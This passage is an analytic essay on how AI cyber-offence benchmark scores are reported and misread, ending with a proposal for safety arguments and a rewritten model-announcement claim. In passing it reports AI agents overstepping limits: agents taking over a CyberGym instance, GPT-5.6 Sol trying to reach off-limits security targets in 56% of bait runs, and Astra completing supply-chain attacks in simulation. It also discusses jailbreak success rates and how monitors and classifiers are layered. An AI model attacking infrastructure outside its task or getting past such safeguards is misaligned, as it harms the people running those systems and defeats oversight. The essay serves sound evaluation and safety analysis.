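Reflection describes strong CTF performance as "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world uplift, and OpenAI uses the same phrase about its three tests and the High level. Hardly anyone disputes the warning that a high score is not sufficient. But calling a high score necessary supports reassurance about low scores, because if every model that could do serious harm would score well, then a model that scores badly could not do serious harm.

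This is plausible for attacks that a model carries out alone, because a model that can't exploit one simple program is unlikely to get through a defended company network.

It is much less plausible for uplift. OpenAI's study of past incidents suggests that severe attacks required all three skills, but the attacker can supply some and the model the rest. Someone who is already good at running operations may need only a model that finds flaws. OpenAI's definition of High allows for this, since automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws is enough by itself to qualify. A model could qualify this way and still do badly on the cyber range. CTF challenges also leave out phishing and other deception, where a model that is poor at exploits might still help a lot.

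Ten of Beam's 50 challenges came from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attack scenarios. GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in that suite when Irregular tested it. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* still concludes that the model offers a notable boost, particularly to moderately skilled operators. A model can therefore provide uplift without succeeding on long scenarios. But because GPT-5.3-Codex did well on shorter tasks, its example doesn't show that a model which failed everything would still be useful.

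Even when an attack requires a certain ability, a model may have that ability without scoring highly on a test of it. Reflection accepts that a better scaffold would probably raise Beam's results, but thinks the gap between Beam and an autonomous attacker is too wide for this to change its conclusion. That may be right, but a more careful claim would be that a model able to carry out an attack alone would score well on these challenges if the testers gave it good tools, enough time and suitable prompts. A low score then supports a limited conclusion about autonomy, and uplift needs a separate trial.

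OpenAI also treated passing all three thresholds as necessary for a High rating, and kept earlier models below High because they had missed at least one. The difference is that once a model had passed all three, OpenAI stopped using the thresholds to rule out High, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

### What designers do to guide readers

Designers can put a warning in the paper. Wang and colleagues write that higher ExploitGym scores show stronger exploitation ability or risk, "but not necessarily better or safer models overall". The sentence comes at the end of their discussion of related work, where few people who quote the score will see it. They put another useful caution on the first page, where they note that the main experiments ran with safeguards disabled.

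Brumley told a reporter that ExploitBench covers one type of vulnerability in a very sophisticated and heavily audited target, and that models might not get the same results against a web application. Many web applications are far less hardened than Chrome, so a model that fails on Chrome's engine might still do well against them.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* included the warning, but it described the benchmark's automatic nudges as occasional human hints, a mistake The Decoder also made. An article can evidently include a designer's caution and still misreport the method.

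Private correspondence helps a little. For example, the estimate of what share of ExploitGym's tasks can be solved became public because an analyst emailed the designers. More people would see it if it were in the paper or on the leaderboard.

Designers and users can also retire old tasks and label those that remain. OpenAI replaced part of its CTF set in July 2025, removing tasks that were trivial or tested nothing meaningful. It has since enlarged its cyber range several times, and it now reports only the professional-level CTF results. These changes keep the tests informative, but scores can't be compared over time unless each is labelled with the test version. OpenAI stated that its 90% result on CVE-Bench came from version 1.0 and covered 34 of the 40 tasks, and anyone who cites the result should include those details.

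Once a benchmark is public, its designers can do little beyond this. Jingxuan He of the Berkeley team did not know who had set up the copy of CyberGym that OpenAI's agents took over, and designers who don't know who is running their test can hardly check how people describe the results. Evaluators that keep their tests private, as Irregular does, have more influence because they see every result. Irregular used that influence when it explained, alongside its findings, that "High" is a conservative way of deploying a model.

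For a public benchmark, the most practical step is probably to have the scoring software print, in the same block as the percentage, the version, the filters, the limits and a one-line statement of what the test does not measure. People could still remove these details, but they would have to do it deliberately.

### Common misreadings

Some misreadings start with developers and others with journalists. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that GPT-5.3-Codex is the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. In the model's system card, OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk", although Critical is a level of capability, not of risk. OpenAI has blurred this distinction too, referring in the GPT-5.3-Codex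 card to "High capability" in biology on one page and "High risk" on another.

| Misreading | Case | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| A low score shows that a model is safe | Krishna and colleagues on Nova 2.0 Lite's failed exploits | The model failed under those conditions |
| A score with filters on shows what a model can't do | None identified, though GPT-5.5's zero on ExploitGym could mislead in this way | The filters stopped plain requests; without them the model solved 120 tasks |
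| A high score is a mark of quality | Reflection's caption to its cyber results, which announces that Beam "outperforms all Western open-source models" | Beam is better at attacking than those models |
| A precaution is a finding | Altman on GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI could not exclude the ability |
| A capability level is a level of risk | Axios on Astra | The model can do certain things if nothing stops it |
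| A capability test is a safety test | Doan and Anderson, who discuss ExploitGym under the heading of "AI safety tests" | The test measures skill at attacking |
| A few models stand for the whole field | Meta on "frontier LLMs" | Four open models did badly |
| Today's score predicts next year's | Michael Price of the security firm VulnCheck, who expected gains of about 1% a month or quarter | Models had reached that level on that date |

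Calling these "safety tests" may mislead readers the most, because people expect a high score on a safety test to be good news, as it is when a crash test shows that a car protects its passengers. A higher score on ExploitGym means that a model can turn more software bugs into attacks.

Price's forecast of 1% a month, in the same Infosecurity Magazine article, was soon out of date. GPT-5.5 was then averaging 5.51 out of 16 on ExploitBench, and by September OpenAI was reporting a perfect score for Astra. Contamination may explain part of the rise, but not enough to make the forecast accurate.

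### The opposite error

Test results can also make a model look more harmful than it is. Riegler and colleagues used five copies of a small model to generate 225 attempts to get forbidden answers from each of two larger models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI judge classified 40% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers as compliant. One of the researchers read all 90 and found nothing that would help anyone cause harm. The judge had often counted neatly structured refusals as compliance. For GPT-4o, the same check lowered the rate from 60.9% to 45.8%, so the judge had also greatly understated the difference between the two models.

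The zero for Claude Sonnet 4 may be too low, because it depends on a single reader who kept no record of individual decisions. Two automated graders that scored every answer by a published rubric put the rate at about 12% and 5%. Both figures are still well below 40%, and both graders also found far more harmful content in GPT-4o's answers. The test measured safeguards, and only some of the requests concerned hacking, but a cyber benchmark that relies on an AI judge can go wrong in the same way.

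Riegler and colleagues connect the problem to a US export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to comply. According to Anthropic, the trigger was a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after CAISI had tested the safeguards.

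Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, and officials may have had reasons they did not publish. If Anthropic's account is accurate, though, the government treated evidence that someone had got past a filter as evidence of new harmful ability. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time without extra expertise. The same comparison would improve reports of capability scores, because a model's success on a task means less if a free tool can already do it.

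### What a safety argument would add

A developer can argue that a model is safe in two main ways. It can argue that the model is unable to cause the harm even when someone capable tries to make it do so, or that the model is able to but safeguards will prevent it. Capability tests directly address the first argument if the elicitation is good. For the second, they show only how much the safeguards have to stop.

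Amazon, Meta and Reflection rely mainly on the first argument or on a comparison with existing models. Meta and Reflection have little choice, because safeguards on an open-weight model are easy to remove. OpenAI could not use the first argument for Astra after rating it Critical, so its account shows what the second argument involves.

OpenAI divides the danger into misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model itself. Against misuse, it tested how often Astra refuses disguised requests, reran jailbreaks from earlier testing, and commissioned new attempts from inside and outside the company. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% on cyber jailbreaks leaves about one request in 12. If each disguised request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten of them would get at least one past the model 59% of the time:

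1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

OpenAI therefore doesn't rely on refusals alone. It also uses classifiers to check traffic and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The important measure is how often an attacker gets through all the layers together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the layers in combination because they may share a weakness that separate tests would miss.

OpenAI tested for unauthorised action by using the hardest ExploitGym tasks as bait, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, tried to reach the off-limits targets in 56% of runs that simulated the benchmark. Astra never did. In another test, after an automated reviewer had just rejected one of the agent's actions, Astra never tried to get around the decision. These results are encouraging,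 but OpenAI designed the bait test after the Hugging Face incident, and the test closely resembles it. AISI's simulation was less reassuring, as Astra completed supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs. A safety argument has to address both OpenAI's and AISI's results.

The remaining parts concern what happens if the model misbehaves. OpenAI tightened containment over the summer and also added monitors that can automatically stop a task the released model is running. OpenAI believes its July production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but it based this on retrospective tests, when it already knew what to look for.

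Anyone making such an argument also has to specify the product and its users. OpenAI's published capability results for Astra reflect a special access programme for defenders, not the default product, and the people in that programme need to be assessed separately. The argument can also go out of date, because each adjustment to the monitors changes the system that the original evidence was based on. OpenAI already plans such adjustments, since it expects the monitors to interrupt some legitimate work and wants to reduce those interruptions.

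### Rewriting a misleading claim

Suppose a company announces its new model, Larch, with this invented sentence:

> In independent safety tests, Larch solved just 8% of hacking challenges, confirming that it poses no meaningful cyber risk.

Suppose also that the company ran ExploitGym itself with the model's filters off, and that Larch solved 72 of the 898 tasks. The evidence would support something like this:

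> With its misuse filters off, Larch turned 72 of ExploitGym's 898 known bugs (8%) into working exploits. The company ran the test and gave the model one two-hour attempt at each task, with the targets' standard defences switched off. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks have no solution, so Larch solved roughly 11 to 13% of the solvable ones. The test does not measure how much Larch would help a human attacker, whether it would attack anything without being asked, or how well its filters work. The company tested the filters separately and has published the results.

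The revision drops "independent" because the company tested its own model, and "safety" because the test measures skill at attacking. It also drops "just", which made the number sound small without giving readers anything to compare it with. The claim about risk is removed and not replaced, because a single capability score can't support one.

The last sentence of the new version is the only one about protection, and the company can print it only if it is true. If the company has not tested the filters, it should say that instead.
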